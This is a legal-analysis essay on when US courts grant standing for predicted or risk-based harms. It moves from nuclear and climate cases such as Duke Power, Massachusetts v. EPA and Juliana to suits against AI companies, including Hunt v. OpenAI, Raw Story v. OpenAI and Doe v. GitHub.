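Other plaintiffs did get into court that year over preparations for nuclear war. The Air Force was building radio towers for a network that would keep working through the interference from nuclear explosions. Environmental Law Reporter's *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988) records that the Ninth Circuit found standing because the plaintiffs' members lived in or used the areas that the towers affected. The court then ruled against them on the question they cared about most, holding that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of a nuclear war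 before building the towers.

### The warm lakes of the Carolinas

Ten years earlier, neighbors of two planned nuclear power plants had used a similar approach in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case. They challenged the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Insurers would cover no more than $60 million a plant. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident, at a reactor much smaller than later ones, could kill 3,400 people at once, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Act limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, or 8% of that property damage. Congress promised to consider further help for victims but did not say how much.

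An environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived near the sites sued in 1973. According to the trial judge's opinion in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, they sought only a declaration that the limit was unconstitutional, not damages or an injunction. They argued that the Act would deprive them of full compensation after a nuclear disaster. If they had relied on that injury alone, they would have had to show that a disaster was likely enough to support standing.

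Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, expressly left open whether the possibility of an accident, or the neighbors' present fear of one, was concrete enough for standing. He relied instead on the plants' normal operation, which would discharge warm water into two nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. The U.S. Supreme Court described the radiation as apparently "a direct and present injury". The plants were still under construction, but nobody doubted that they would have these effects once they were running.

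The neighbors also had to connect the warm lakes to the limit on liability. The trial judge had found a substantial likelihood that Duke Power could not finish and operate the plants without the limit, and without the plants the lakes would stay cool. Such arguments often fail when they depend on what a company would choose to do, but here the industry could hardly dismiss the prediction as speculation, because it had made the same prediction itself. To get the law passed, its executives had told Congress in the 1950s that they would not build reactors without protection from liability, and Congress had heard similar testimony when it renewed the Act in 1975.

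The defendants replied that without the Act the government would have built its own reactors and warmed the same lakes. Burger answered that private companies were operating the plants. The defendants also argued that an injury must be connected to the right the plaintiff asserts. Burger held that this requirement applied only to suits by taxpayers. Other plaintiffs need an injury that a favorable ruling would probably prevent or repair, but it need not be connected to their legal argument.

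The neighbors then lost because the Court upheld the limit as a rational way to encourage nuclear power and a fair substitute for suing a company that a disaster might have ruined.

Justice Potter Stewart thought the plaintiffs lacked standing. He wrote that "an interest in the local water temperature" did not entitle anyone to challenge a law about liability for an accident that had not happened. The plaintiffs' interest was linked to the law because striking it down might put the plants out of business, but on that theory a plaintiff could challenge any law that the defendant needed to survive. Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) describes the majority's route to the merits as "lengthy and circuitous" and suggests that the potential for a nuclear catastrophe may limit the decision as a precedent. Justice William Rehnquist thought the trial court had lacked jurisdiction,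 but said he could understand why his colleagues wanted to remove the doubt about an important statute.

Stewart is right that the warm water had almost nothing to do with the legal claim, but in this case it identified sensible plaintiffs. People who live beside a lake that cools a reactor are also the most likely to be left with uncompensated losses after a meltdown. The requirement of a local injury let them sue and excluded someone at the other end of the country, even though the Court never decided whether exposure to the risk of a meltdown counted as an injury.

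Clifford Johnson cited *Duke Power*, but Beezer answered that the neighbors in that case had standing because of immediate effects on their surroundings, not because of a hypothetical disaster. Launch on warning did not affect anything around Johnson's home unless missiles were launched. Wagner had the same difficulty in Hawaii, thousands of miles from the collider. A plaintiff relying on *Duke Power* has to identify some ordinary harm, even a small one, that the dangerous activity is already causing or is sure to cause.

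The harm must also come from what the plaintiff says is illegal. In *California v. Texas* (2021), states challenged the part of the Affordable Care Act that told people to buy health insurance. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, partly because some of the costs they complained about came from other parts of the law. The neighbors in *Duke Power* could meet this requirement because the trial judge had found that the plants depended on the limit they were challenging. If Duke Power had been willing to build the plants without the limit, the lakes would have been just as warm, but the neighbors could not have relied on that harm to challenge the Act.

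## Massachusetts v. EPA and the youth climate cases

Standing is harder to show in climate cases than it was for the neighbors in *Duke Power*, who lived beside the lakes that one company's reactors would warm. Everyone faces harm from climate change and billions of people contribute to it, so a defendant can argue that the plaintiff is no worse off than anybody else and that stopping one source will make little difference. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case brought by a state, the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by one vote. Federal judges have since accepted that some young people have personal injuries from climate change, but have dismissed the largest of the youth suits for other reasons.

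### A state and its coastline

In 1999, 19 private organizations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgment, contributes to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. EPA refused in 2003, saying that the Act did not let it regulate greenhouse gases to address climate change and that doing so would be unwise anyway. Twelve states, several local governments and several environmental groups challenged the refusal. In the D.C. Circuit, Judge David Sentelle, who later objected to "probabilistic harm" in the tire-pressure case, thought they lacked standing because global warming harmed "humanity at large".

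In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that only one plaintiff needed standing and that Massachusetts had it. According to the state's evidence, the sea had risen 10 to 20 centimeters over the twentieth century and had begun to take coastal land. Massachusetts owned much of that land, including about 53 coastal parks, beaches and wildlife sanctuaries. One witness said the coast could lose roughly 14 acres per mile by 2100.

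EPA did not dispute that emissions cause warming, but it argued that new American cars contributed too little to matter and that growth in China and India would cancel out any reduction. Stevens answered that American transportation produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide. He added that agencies usually deal with large problems in small steps, so courts could not review most regulatory decisions if nobody could sue over a small step. The state had to show only that new standards would slow the growth of emissions, "no matter what happens elsewhere", not that they would reverse global warming.

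Stevens also wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". In a footnote, he quoted the D.C. Circuit's forest-fire case, *Mountain States*, for the rule that a more drastic injury requires a smaller increase in probability to establish standing. This is probably the closest the Supreme Court has come to endorsing a sliding scale, but it is weak support for one, because the footnote concerned how long new cars would take to replace old ones and Massachusetts said it was already losing land.

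### Special solicitude

The majority relaxed the usual standing rules for Massachusetts in two ways. First, Congress had created a right to challenge EPA's refusal in court, and a plaintiff with such a procedural right need not meet all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy. She needs to show only "some possibility" that a win will prompt the agency to reconsider. The same rule applies to the neighbor of the proposed dam in *Lujan*, though she still needs a concrete interest to protect, such as her home.

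Second, Stevens wrote that Massachusetts was entitled to "special solicitude" as a state. When it joined the Union, it gave up powers that a country could use to protect its territory. It cannot invade Rhode Island to reduce emissions there or negotiate a treaty with China, and federal law might override its own limits on car emissions. Stevens relied on a 1907 case in which Georgia sued copper companies across the border in Tennessee, although the state owned very little of the land their fumes were damaging.

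Stevens did not explain how much difference this solicitude made. After announcing it, he applied the usual standing requirements and found that the state had the same kind of injury as any landowner. Later judges can therefore treat the case as a precedent for anyone losing property to the sea, or only for states with a procedural right.

### Roberts's dissent

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito, would have dismissed the case. He said this implied no view on whether global warming was real or serious. He considered special solicitude an invention and "an implicit concession" that the plaintiffs could not meet the normal test. In his view, Georgia's case was about which remedies a state could get, and the Clean Air Act provision that allowed the suit treated states like everyone else.

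Chief Justice Roberts's strongest argument in dissent was that the majority used one injury to show a personal stake and another to show causation and redress. If the injury was lost coastal land, the plaintiffs had to connect that loss to emissions from new American vehicles. All American vehicles together produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases, and the emission standards the plaintiffs sought would apply only to new ones. A witness predicted that the sea would rise 20 to 70 centimeters by 2100, but the computer model used to map the coast had an average error of about 30 centimeters. Roberts also thought that relying on a century-long forecast made the requirement of imminence "utterly toothless".

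A rough calculation helps to show why the two sides disagreed. Suppose the standards eventually cut vehicle emissions by a quarter, which is about 1% of world greenhouse gases, and that sea-level rise and land loss fell by the same 1%. The predicted rise would shrink by only 2 to 7 millimeters, far less than the model's error. But the state would keep about a seventh of an acre per mile of coast, and a landowner who loses a seventh of an acre to a neighbor's bulldozer can certainly sue. (The estimate is generous, because past emissions will cause some of the rise whatever EPA does.)

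Roberts was right that nobody could say which land the emissions standards would save. That mattered less for Massachusetts than it would have for the owner of one beach house, because the state owned so much of the coast that it would bear a large share of whatever losses occurred. The states in the 2019 census case had the same advantage.

The decision also led EPA to formally find in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and to set emission standards for cars the following year. But a court order of this kind gives a plaintiff no lasting protection, and in 2025 EPA proposed to rescind the finding.

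### What remains of the states' advantage

The Supreme Court has made little use of special solicitude since 2007. In *American Electric Power Co. v. Connecticut* (2011), several states sued five power companies that produced about 2.5% of human carbon dioxide emissions. The justices split 4–4 on standing, which left in place a lower-court ruling that the states had standing. They then unanimously rejected the states' federal claim because the Clean Air Act had displaced it.

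In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines on which noncitizens immigration officers should arrest first. The trial judge had found that the guidelines would cost the states money for prisons, health care and schools. Eight justices held that the states lacked standing. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, reasoned that courts have not traditionally let one party sue because the government failed to arrest or prosecute another. He added that federal policies often affect state budgets indirectly and that standing based on such effects can become too attenuated. In a footnote, he distinguished *Massachusetts* as a case about the denial of a petition that a statute had authorized, not a decision about whom to arrest.

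Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Barrett, went further and suggested that lower courts leave special solicitude "on the shelf". Only Alito, who had joined Roberts's dissent in 2007, thought the reasoning of *Massachusetts* applied just as strongly to Texas. *"Special Solicitude" or "Special Hostility?"* (Myers and Smith, 2024) discusses state standing in environmental cases.

States can still sue over ordinary injuries. A week after the Texas decision, the Supreme Court let Missouri challenge student loan forgiveness because a loan company the state had created would lose about $44 million a year in fees. A state's main advantage over other plaintiffs is now probably that it owns more property and pays for more services, so a federal policy is more likely to cost it money.

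### Different arms

Stevens answered Sentelle's point about "humanity at large" by citing *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998). In that case, a group of voters believed that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, was legally a "political committee" and so had to disclose its donors and spending. The commission disagreed and dismissed their complaint, which left them without information that every other voter in the country also lacked.

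Justice Breyer wrote for six justices that the voters could sue anyway. He explained that the generalized grievances the Supreme Court had dismissed were usually abstract as well as widely shared, whereas the voters' lack of information was concrete.

Justice Scalia dissented because he thought the voters' lack of information was no different from that of the taxpayer who had wanted to see the Central Intelligence Agency's accounts. But he agreed with the majority that each victim of a mass tort has a personal injury. If an accident burns two people's arms, he wrote, "they are different arms".

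### Twenty-one young plaintiffs in Oregon

In 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government in Oregon, together with an environmental group and the climate scientist James Hansen, who represented "future generations". They argued that the government had violated their constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life" by leasing land for drilling and mining and subsidizing fossil fuels. They asked the court to order the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air. Their experts said that the concentration of carbon dioxide had to fall from more than 410 parts per million to 350.

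In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit accepted much of the young plaintiffs' argument for standing. Judge Andrew Hurwitz, writing for a 2–1 majority, found that some of them had concrete and personal injuries. Jaime B. said that water scarcity had forced her to leave her home and separated her from relatives on the Navajo Reservation. Levi D. had evacuated his coastal home several times because of flooding. Citing *Massachusetts*, Hurwitz rejected the argument that these injuries did not count because climate change affects everyone.

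He also found enough evidence of causation for a trial. The United States produced about 15% of the world's emissions, and about a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit had held that the emissions of five oil refineries contributed too little to climate change to support standing. The courts have not said how large a contribution must be, but the threshold evidently lies between those refineries' share and the 6% in *Massachusetts*.

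The plaintiffs lost on redressability, which Hurwitz divided into two questions. The first was whether the order they wanted would probably reduce their injuries. He was skeptical, because their own experts said that ending federal support for fossil fuels would not be enough and that the country had to transform its energy system. He declined to follow *Massachusetts* on this point because that case involved a state and a procedural right.

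On the second question, Hurwitz held that a federal court did not have the power to issue the order. A judge would have to decide whether the government's plan was good enough and then supervise it for decades. Assessing the plan would involve choices about matters such as public transit and how fast to move to renewable energy. Hurwitz reached this result "reluctantly" and told the plaintiffs to take their case to Congress, the President and the voters.

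These two objections are hard to satisfy together. An order that only stopped new drilling leases would be easy for a judge to write and enforce but would do little about climate change, while one large enough to solve the problem would put a judge in charge of energy policy. *Massachusetts* avoided this difficulty because the Supreme Court counted a small reduction as redress and left EPA to decide what standards to set. If a plaintiff must show more than a small reduction, the problems with the most contributors will be the hardest to bring to court.

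In 2021, the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Juliana v. United States*. The plaintiffs then dropped their request for a court-ordered plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and asked only for a declaration that the government was violating the Constitution. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit ordered the trial judge to dismiss that version too, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year.

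### Staton and the asteroid

Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defenses as an asteroid approached. She added in a footnote that the comparison would be more accurate if the government had also sped up the asteroid. Judge Pooler had warned in the mad cow case that loose standing rules would let citizens sue NASA over meteorites. Staton's position partly answers that objection, because she would let people sue only over a danger the government had helped create.

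She argued that the Constitution does not allow the government to willfully destroy the nation. She based this "perpetuity principle" on the Preamble's promise to secure liberty for "our Posterity", the President's oath, and Abraham Lincoln's argument that no government provides for its own termination. She limited the principle to existential threats with a point of no return so that it would not cover ordinary pollution.

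Staton also defined the injury differently from Hurwitz, as irreversible and catastrophic climate change, most of which had not happened yet. In her view, a court could redress that injury without stopping climate change, since even an order that postponed the point of no return would help. She thought a judge could supervise the remedy, as judges had done when they desegregated schools and reformed prisons, and could use scientific evidence such as the 350 parts per million figure to decide how much the government had to do.

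Her theory makes redress easier to show, but an order might delay the harm only briefly. If ending federal leases removed a quarter of American emissions and nobody replaced the fuel, world emissions would fall by about 4%. A threshold that was 20 years away would arrive about nine months later. Other producers would replace some of the fuel, so the real delay would be shorter. Still, a person facing irreversible harm gains something from a delay of even a few months, and under *Massachusetts* it should not matter that the order leaves most of the danger in place.

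Her reasoning would be stronger for a disaster that any one of several actors could cause alone. If five chemical plants each have an independent 1% chance of destroying a town, closing one cuts the town's risk from about 4.9% to 3.9%, even if the other four stay open. With climate change, no single source determines whether the harm occurs.

Hurwitz replied that if the right at stake was the nation's survival, the plaintiffs probably lacked standing to enforce it. He wrote that the end of the Republic "would be felt by all citizens equally", so the injury would not be particularized. This is persuasive if he meant the loss of the country's political institutions, which Americans hold in common, but not if he meant a catastrophe that kills people, whose injuries would be as separate as the burned arms in Scalia's example. His remark was not necessary to the decision, but a defendant accused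 of risking a national catastrophe would probably quote it.

### Discounting the future

The next group of young plaintiffs, eighteen Californians, brought a narrower challenge to how EPA weighs the costs and benefits of a rule. EPA often discounts future amounts to convert them into today's money. At a rate of 2% a year, $100 of damage 50 years from now counts as about $37. The plaintiffs argued that this practice discriminated against children and led EPA to allow too much pollution.

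In April 2026, a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel affirmed the dismissal of the children's suit in *G.B. v. USEPA*. Judge Milan Smith held first that the alleged discrimination was not an injury. He reasoned that discounting favors present consumption over future consumption, and that children are consumers now too. They may suffer more of the future harm because they will live longer, but an unequal effect does not establish unconstitutional discrimination.

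The plaintiffs also relied on fires, floods and illness, and the government conceded that at least one of them had described a real injury from climate change. Smith assumed this was correct but found six links between discounting and that injury:

1. EPA considers a new rule on greenhouse gases.
2. It discounts the rule's future costs and benefits.
3. It relies on the discounted figures when it issues the rule.
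4. The rule is weaker than it would have been without discounting.
5. The extra emissions warm the climate and cause extreme weather.
6. The weather makes the plaintiffs' injuries worse.

He thought each of the first three required speculation about what officials would do, as in *Clapper*. The Trump administration had told EPA to consider greenhouse gases as little as the law allowed and generally not to put a dollar value on their effects. That made a future rule based on discounted climate damage unlikely, at least for a while. When a government stops regulating emissions, plaintiffs therefore have a harder time challenging how it regulates them.

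Courts have applied the same reasoning against opponents of climate regulation. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Youth Challenge to Federal Regulatory Accounting Policies* compares the ruling with *Louisiana v. Biden* and *Missouri v. Biden*, in which appeals courts found similar predictions too attenuated. In those cases, Republican-led states had objected that the Biden administration's estimates of climate damage were too high.

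### Three executive orders

In 2025, 22 children and young adults challenged three executive orders in which President Trump told federal agencies to promote fossil fuels and other domestic energy. Three of the plaintiffs had also been plaintiffs in *Juliana*. Several others, including Rikki Held, had won a climate case against Montana. The Montana Supreme Court held in 2024 that they had standing to enforce the state constitution's right to a clean and healthful environment.

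In *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), a nonprecedential June decision, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of young plaintiffs' challenge to executive orders without deciding whether they had an injury in fact. On traceability, the court held that the plaintiffs could only speculate that the orders caused the many agency actions they feared. The orders set broad goals and directed agencies to pursue them only as existing law allowed.

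This part of the ruling is not entirely convincing. In the census case, the Supreme Court accepted a prediction about how millions of households would respond to a question. It is surely easier to predict that agencies will try to do what the President has ordered. The judges argued more persuasively on redressability that agencies could take many of the same actions under other legal authority even if a court blocked the orders.

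The plaintiffs had tried to avoid the problem that arose in *Juliana* by asking the court to forbid conduct rather than supervise a plan. But they wanted it to block every action that carried out the orders, including some they had not identified, and to undo staff cuts, research grant cancellations and changes to government websites. The Ninth Circuit asked how a judge would decide whether an agency had approved a coal lease because of the orders or for some other reason. The trial judge had predicted that the hearings would last for the "collective lifetimes" of everyone involved.

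The judges also objected that the plaintiffs were bypassing the procedures Congress had created for challenging individual agency decisions. Those procedures remain available, and Massachusetts used them in its 2007 case. A plaintiff who challenges a single decision has less trouble with traceability and asks the judge for a manageable order. But if each decision adds only a little to the danger, the government can argue that none of them matters much by itself.

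### The federal government sues too early

The federal government has also failed to establish standing based on a predicted harm. In April 2025, Hawaii announced that it would sue fossil fuel companies in state court. Two days later, the United States asked a federal court to block the lawsuit, claiming that the suit would interfere with federal authority, commerce and energy policy. Hawaii filed its suit the following day.

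In *United States v. State of Hawaii* (2026), Judge Helen Gillmor of the federal district court in Hawaii, who had dismissed the collider case, ruled that the United States met none of the three requirements for standing. To find an injury, she would have had to predict what claims Hawaii would bring, whether it would win, how the companies would react, and whether their reaction would harm the United States. A federal judge in Michigan had dismissed a similar suit in January.

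The federal government ordinarily has standing to enforce its own laws. Here, however, it was trying to stop a lawsuit between a state and private companies, and Gillmor required the government to show how that lawsuit would injure it. She also thought a federal judge should not halt a state court case because of a speculative harm.

The United States had predicted that Hawaii would try to regulate greenhouse gases and interstate pollution, but Hawaii instead accused the companies of deceptive marketing. Judge Gillmor offered the federal government a chance to revise its complaint to address the actual lawsuit, but it declined. She held that even with a revised complaint, the harm would have been too speculative because it depended on Hawaii winning and on what the companies did next.

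## Hunt v. OpenAI and other federal rulings on AI risk

In May 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer representing himself, asked the federal court in Hawaii to bar OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from offering its products in the state until it could show that it had adopted "comprehensive safety measures". Judge Jill Otake dismissed his complaint that September for lack of standing. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner had earlier tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider in the same court.

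In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt wrote that before suing he had spent two years working with state legislators on a Hawaii Office of AI Safety and a rule that regulators should act before harm occurs, but that the proposals had failed early. Most of what he wanted from OpenAI were measures the company had itself promised or recommended, such as spending 20% of its computing power on safety research. He also wanted safeguards against election manipulation and protection for Hawaii's culture and natural resources.

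Hunt brought five claims under state law. In three, he alleged that OpenAI's products were defective, negligently designed and sold without adequate warnings. In the fourth, he alleged that releasing them was a public nuisance. The fifth relied on Hawaii's public trust doctrine, under which the state must protect its natural resources. Otake dismissed that claim permanently because the duty binds the state government and Hunt had sued only a private company. Federal courts can hear state-law claims between citizens of different states, but the plaintiff still needs standing under Article III.

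OpenAI argued that Hunt had no sufficient injury and that he was asking a judge to settle questions of policy. OpenAI also argued, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), that public nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from the use of a lawful product. Otake relied only on the standing argument and did not decide whether the dispute was a political question, the ground on which a trial judge had first dismissed Clifford Johnson's suit over nuclear missiles.

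### "Could" and "may"

Otake quoted eight passages from the complaint and emphasized their conditional words: professional jobs in Hawaii "could" face disruption, AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and they "might" affect defense facilities on the islands. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii considered these possible future harms that depended on a long chain of possibilities, while *Clapper* requires a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". Otake also found the economic and social harms too "general or amorphous" to be concrete.

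Hunt needed to allege facts from which Otake could infer that a particular harm was likely. An allegation that a Honolulu law firm planned to replace its paralegals with ChatGPT by the end of the year would have been much stronger, even with a "may" in it. Words like "could" can't have been the real problem, because any honest description of a future event uses them. If Hunt had written "will" instead, Otake could have rejected the sentence as a bare conclusion.

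Otake did not mention the looser "substantial risk" wording. This probably made no difference, because Hunt's allegations, as Otake described them, gave no basis for judging how large any of the risks was. The omission would matter more to a plaintiff with good evidence of a risk well short of certainty.

Another federal judge treated similar language the same way in *Thele v. Google LLC* (2026). Google had turned on its Gemini AI by default for users of Gmail and other services, though they could switch it off. The plaintiffs said that Gemini "could have" gleaned sensitive information from their messages, and the judge found no concrete harm. Inside Class Actions concludes that a plaintiff must allege what an AI tool actually did, not what it could do. That rule works for damages after *TransUnion*, but it is too broad for injunctions, which exist to prevent harm that has not happened yet.

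### Everyone else in Hawaii

Otake also ruled that Hunt had not shown how the risks would affect him differently from other residents. She was right about this complaint, because the harms he described, to tourism, small businesses and the Hawaiian language, were harms to the state or to other people. Hunt was a lawyer, and he thought lawyers' jobs were among those in danger, but Otake's order records no allegation that he had lost work or expected to.

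Otake's wording is less convincing as a general rule, because after *Akins* a concrete injury can support standing even if everyone shares it. A later judge who took her sentence literally would turn away every plaintiff who feared a disaster large enough to harm everyone. Otake did not have to consider such a disaster, because none of the eight passages she quoted concerned mass death or human extinction.

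Hunt also relied on his "specialized knowledge and expertise" in AI safety and years of advocacy. He cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that he said had allowed people with technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue to sue. Otake answered that a plaintiff who chooses federal court must meet the stricter federal test. She cited *Johnson v. Weinberger*, the missile case, for the rule that professional insight is not a personal stake.

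### The companies that would carry on

OpenAI pointed out that other companies also sold AI systems in Hawaii and that Hunt had not said theirs were any safer. An order against OpenAI alone would leave those companies in business. Otake agreed that Hunt had not explained how such an order would solve the problems he described, so Hunt also failed to show redressability.

Hunt had cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* to argue that a court can act against a major contributor to a problem even if others remain. Otake replied that the standards were looser in that case because Congress had given the state a procedural right, and Hunt had none.

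This distinction is correct but incomplete. Justice Stevens also counted a small reduction in emissions as redress, and that reasoning does not obviously depend on a statute. A better answer to Hunt is that customers can easily replace an AI product, whereas drivers in China do not burn more fuel to make up for new cars that emit less carbon dioxide. A business in Honolulu that lost access to ChatGPT could subscribe to a rival the same afternoon, and its employees' jobs would be in about as much danger as before.

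The argument about rivals is weaker for a catastrophe that any one company could cause alone. Suppose three companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing one. Stopping one company would cut the total risk from about 5.9% to about 4%. But the other two would gain its customers and researchers, and might become less careful or more powerful. If each one's chance rose to 3%, the total would return to about 5.9%. A plaintiff would therefore need evidence about how the rivals would respond, and judges have distrusted that kind of prediction about third parties since *Clapper*.

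Hunt's choice of remedy made standing harder to establish. He asked only that OpenAI stop serving Hawaii. Such an order might have reduced any misinformation ChatGPT was spreading among the state's voters, but it would have done almost nothing about a dangerous model that OpenAI kept developing in California and selling in the other 49 states.

### After the dismissal

Otake gave Hunt until October 8, 2025, to amend his four remaining claims, because he "could conceivably plead" an injury that met the test. She warned him that, as a lawyer, he would not get the leniency judges usually show people who represent themselves.

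He filed a new complaint and again asked for an immediate order against OpenAI. His May request had lapsed when he replaced his first complaint, and he had not renewed it. On October 9 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025), and the company did so within a week. Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that OpenAI largely repeated its earlier position that potential future harms are not injuries and that barring the company from Hawaii would not cure them. No ruling on the motion or the new complaint appears to have been reported since.

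### What a better complaint could fix

A trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, and Otake did not hold that AI risk can never support standing. Several of Hunt's problems came from how he framed the case. Another plaintiff could describe a harm to herself, such as lost work, and support it with documents from her employer. She could sue all the leading American developers together, which would answer much of the argument about rivals. She could also ask for an order about how the companies build and test their systems rather than where they sell them.

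Each of these changes has a drawback. A plaintiff who has lost her job to a chatbot has an ordinary injury, like the neighbors' warm lakes in *Duke Power*, but she would have to show that the conduct she says is illegal caused it. A missing safety test did not cause her job loss if a well-tested chatbot would have replaced her too. Suing more companies would still leave foreign developers outside the case. An order covering more conduct would also come closer to the decades of supervision that the Ninth Circuit refused to undertake in *Juliana*.

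Even a well-drafted complaint would face other obstacles. Nobody can say when an AI catastrophe would occur or how likely it is, and both depend on systems that companies have not yet built and on what users and governments do with them. A plaintiff can use the relaxed standards of *Massachusetts* only if Congress has created a procedural right. The number of people in danger should not be an obstacle, but a judge who follows Otake's wording, or Judge Hurwitz's remark about the end of the Republic, might treat it as one.

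Hunt did have evidence that the collider plaintiffs lacked, because people who run AI companies have warned about their own products, whereas CERN said its machine was safe. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* observes that executives increasingly say their technology could one day threaten humanity. In the mad cow case, the Second Circuit gave weight to the government's own statements about sick cattle, and a defendant's admission should count for at least as much.

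The statements Hunt cited were not specific enough to support standing. He quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but conceded that Altman was probably joking. He also cited the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman and other technology leaders signed in 2023, which ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war but gives no probability or date. Courts had already refused to hear a suit over the risk of accidental nuclear war. An internal estimate tied to a particular model and release date would be far more useful, but a plaintiff would normally get such a document only through discovery, the exchange of evidence that follows if the complaint is not dismissed.

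### A court of law and a town hall

Otake cited *Cousart v. OpenAI LP* (2024), from the federal court in northern California, in support of her ruling. That suit was mainly about OpenAI's use of personal data from the internet to train its models, but the plaintiffs had added long passages about AI's risks to humanity. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the complaint. He accepted that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society", but said the plaintiffs needed to understand that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

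Chhabria's line is weak authority on standing. He was complaining about an overlong document padded with policy grievances that a federal court could not resolve, and he did not ask whether a risk of catastrophe could injure anyone. *Cousart* is better evidence of how a busy judge reacts to such material. A plaintiff with a conventional claim, such as the data claim in that case, may damage it by adding warnings about the fate of humanity.

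### Raw Story's articles

Judges have had more to assess in suits over what a model may output. Raw Story and AlterNet, two news organizations that have together published more than 400,000 articles, sued OpenAI in February 2024. They said that OpenAI had removed the titles, authors' names and copyright notices from thousands of their articles and used the copies to train ChatGPT. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 restricts the removal of such information. The publishers sought damages and an injunction requiring OpenAI to remove their work from its systems.

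Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the suit that November. On damages she followed *TransUnion*. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* explains that she thought the publishers had not described any adverse effect from having their articles in OpenAI's training data without the authors' names. On that view, the articles resembled the credit files that TransUnion never sent to anyone.

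The publishers' request for an injunction depended on ChatGPT's future output. They cited statistics showing that an earlier version had produced a good deal of plagiarized text, and argued that the current version would probably reproduce their articles without credit. McMahon found no "substantial risk" of this. According to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024), she reasoned that ChatGPT was unlikely to replicate any specific article because OpenAI's training data came from so many sources.

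She had a fair point about the evidence, because figures for an old version don't prove much about a new one, and these figures measured plagiarism in general rather than copying of these publishers' work. Her reasoning about the size of the training data is weaker. It suggests that a given answer is unlikely to copy a Raw Story article, but the publishers' injury depended on whether ChatGPT would copy one in any answer to any user. Unlike the Sierra Club in *Summers*, they did not have to identify which member would be harmed, since they owned all the articles and would suffer every infringement themselves.

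McMahon also suspected that the publishers' real objection was that OpenAI had used their work without paying, which this part of the Act does not address. National Law Review's *HUGE RULING ON AI!* (2024) quotes her as "skeptical" that they could allege a stronger injury. She later refused to let them amend the complaint.

Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, reached the opposite conclusion in a similar suit by *The Intercept*, another news outlet. According to Loeb & Loeb (2025), he held that removing copyright information causes the same kind of harm that courts have long recognized in copyright cases, even though the right is comparatively new. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows these cases, calls it curious that Rakoff never mentioned McMahon's decision.

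On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit vacated McMahon's judgment and ordered the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint. The vote was 2–1 (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Raw Story (2026) reports that the majority relied on text extraction, the process that allegedly stripped the copyright information from the articles. Extracting the text allegedly required OpenAI to copy it without permission, which is a traditional copyright injury.

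The Second Circuit revived the publishers' suit because of something OpenAI had allegedly already done. Copyright law treats an unauthorized copy as a wrong even if nobody reads it, whereas a defamatory letter harms no one until somebody reads it. McMahon's judgment no longer stands, so her finding on substantial risk has little force as precedent. But the Second Circuit's decision rests on a past injury, so it does little to help a plaintiff who has only a risk of future harm to rely on.

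### The programmers' code

The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* did persuade a judge that a future output was likely enough to give them standing. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hosts software projects, many of which anyone may reuse if they credit the author and follow the license. GitHub and OpenAI used this public code to build Copilot and Codex, AI tools that suggest code to programmers. Several programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI anonymously, saying that the tools reproduced licensed code without the required credit.

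In May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar of the federal court in northern California held that the plaintiffs could not yet seek damages for copied code, because none had shown that the tools had copied his or her own. But he let them seek an injunction. They had alleged that the companies trained the tools on all of GitHub's public code, which would include theirs. They gave several examples of the tools reproducing well-known code by other people, and cited GitHub research which found that Copilot reproduced code from its training data about 1% of the time. Tigar thought this amounted to a substantial risk that the tools would reproduce the plaintiffs' code too.

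The plaintiffs then added examples in which Copilot had produced code belonging to three of them. In January 2024 Tigar allowed those three to seek damages but not the other two, who had no such examples. This closely matches the distinction in *TransUnion*. Evidence about other people's code could establish a risk, and so support an injunction, but damages required an injury that had already occurred, which only a copy of the plaintiff's own code could show.

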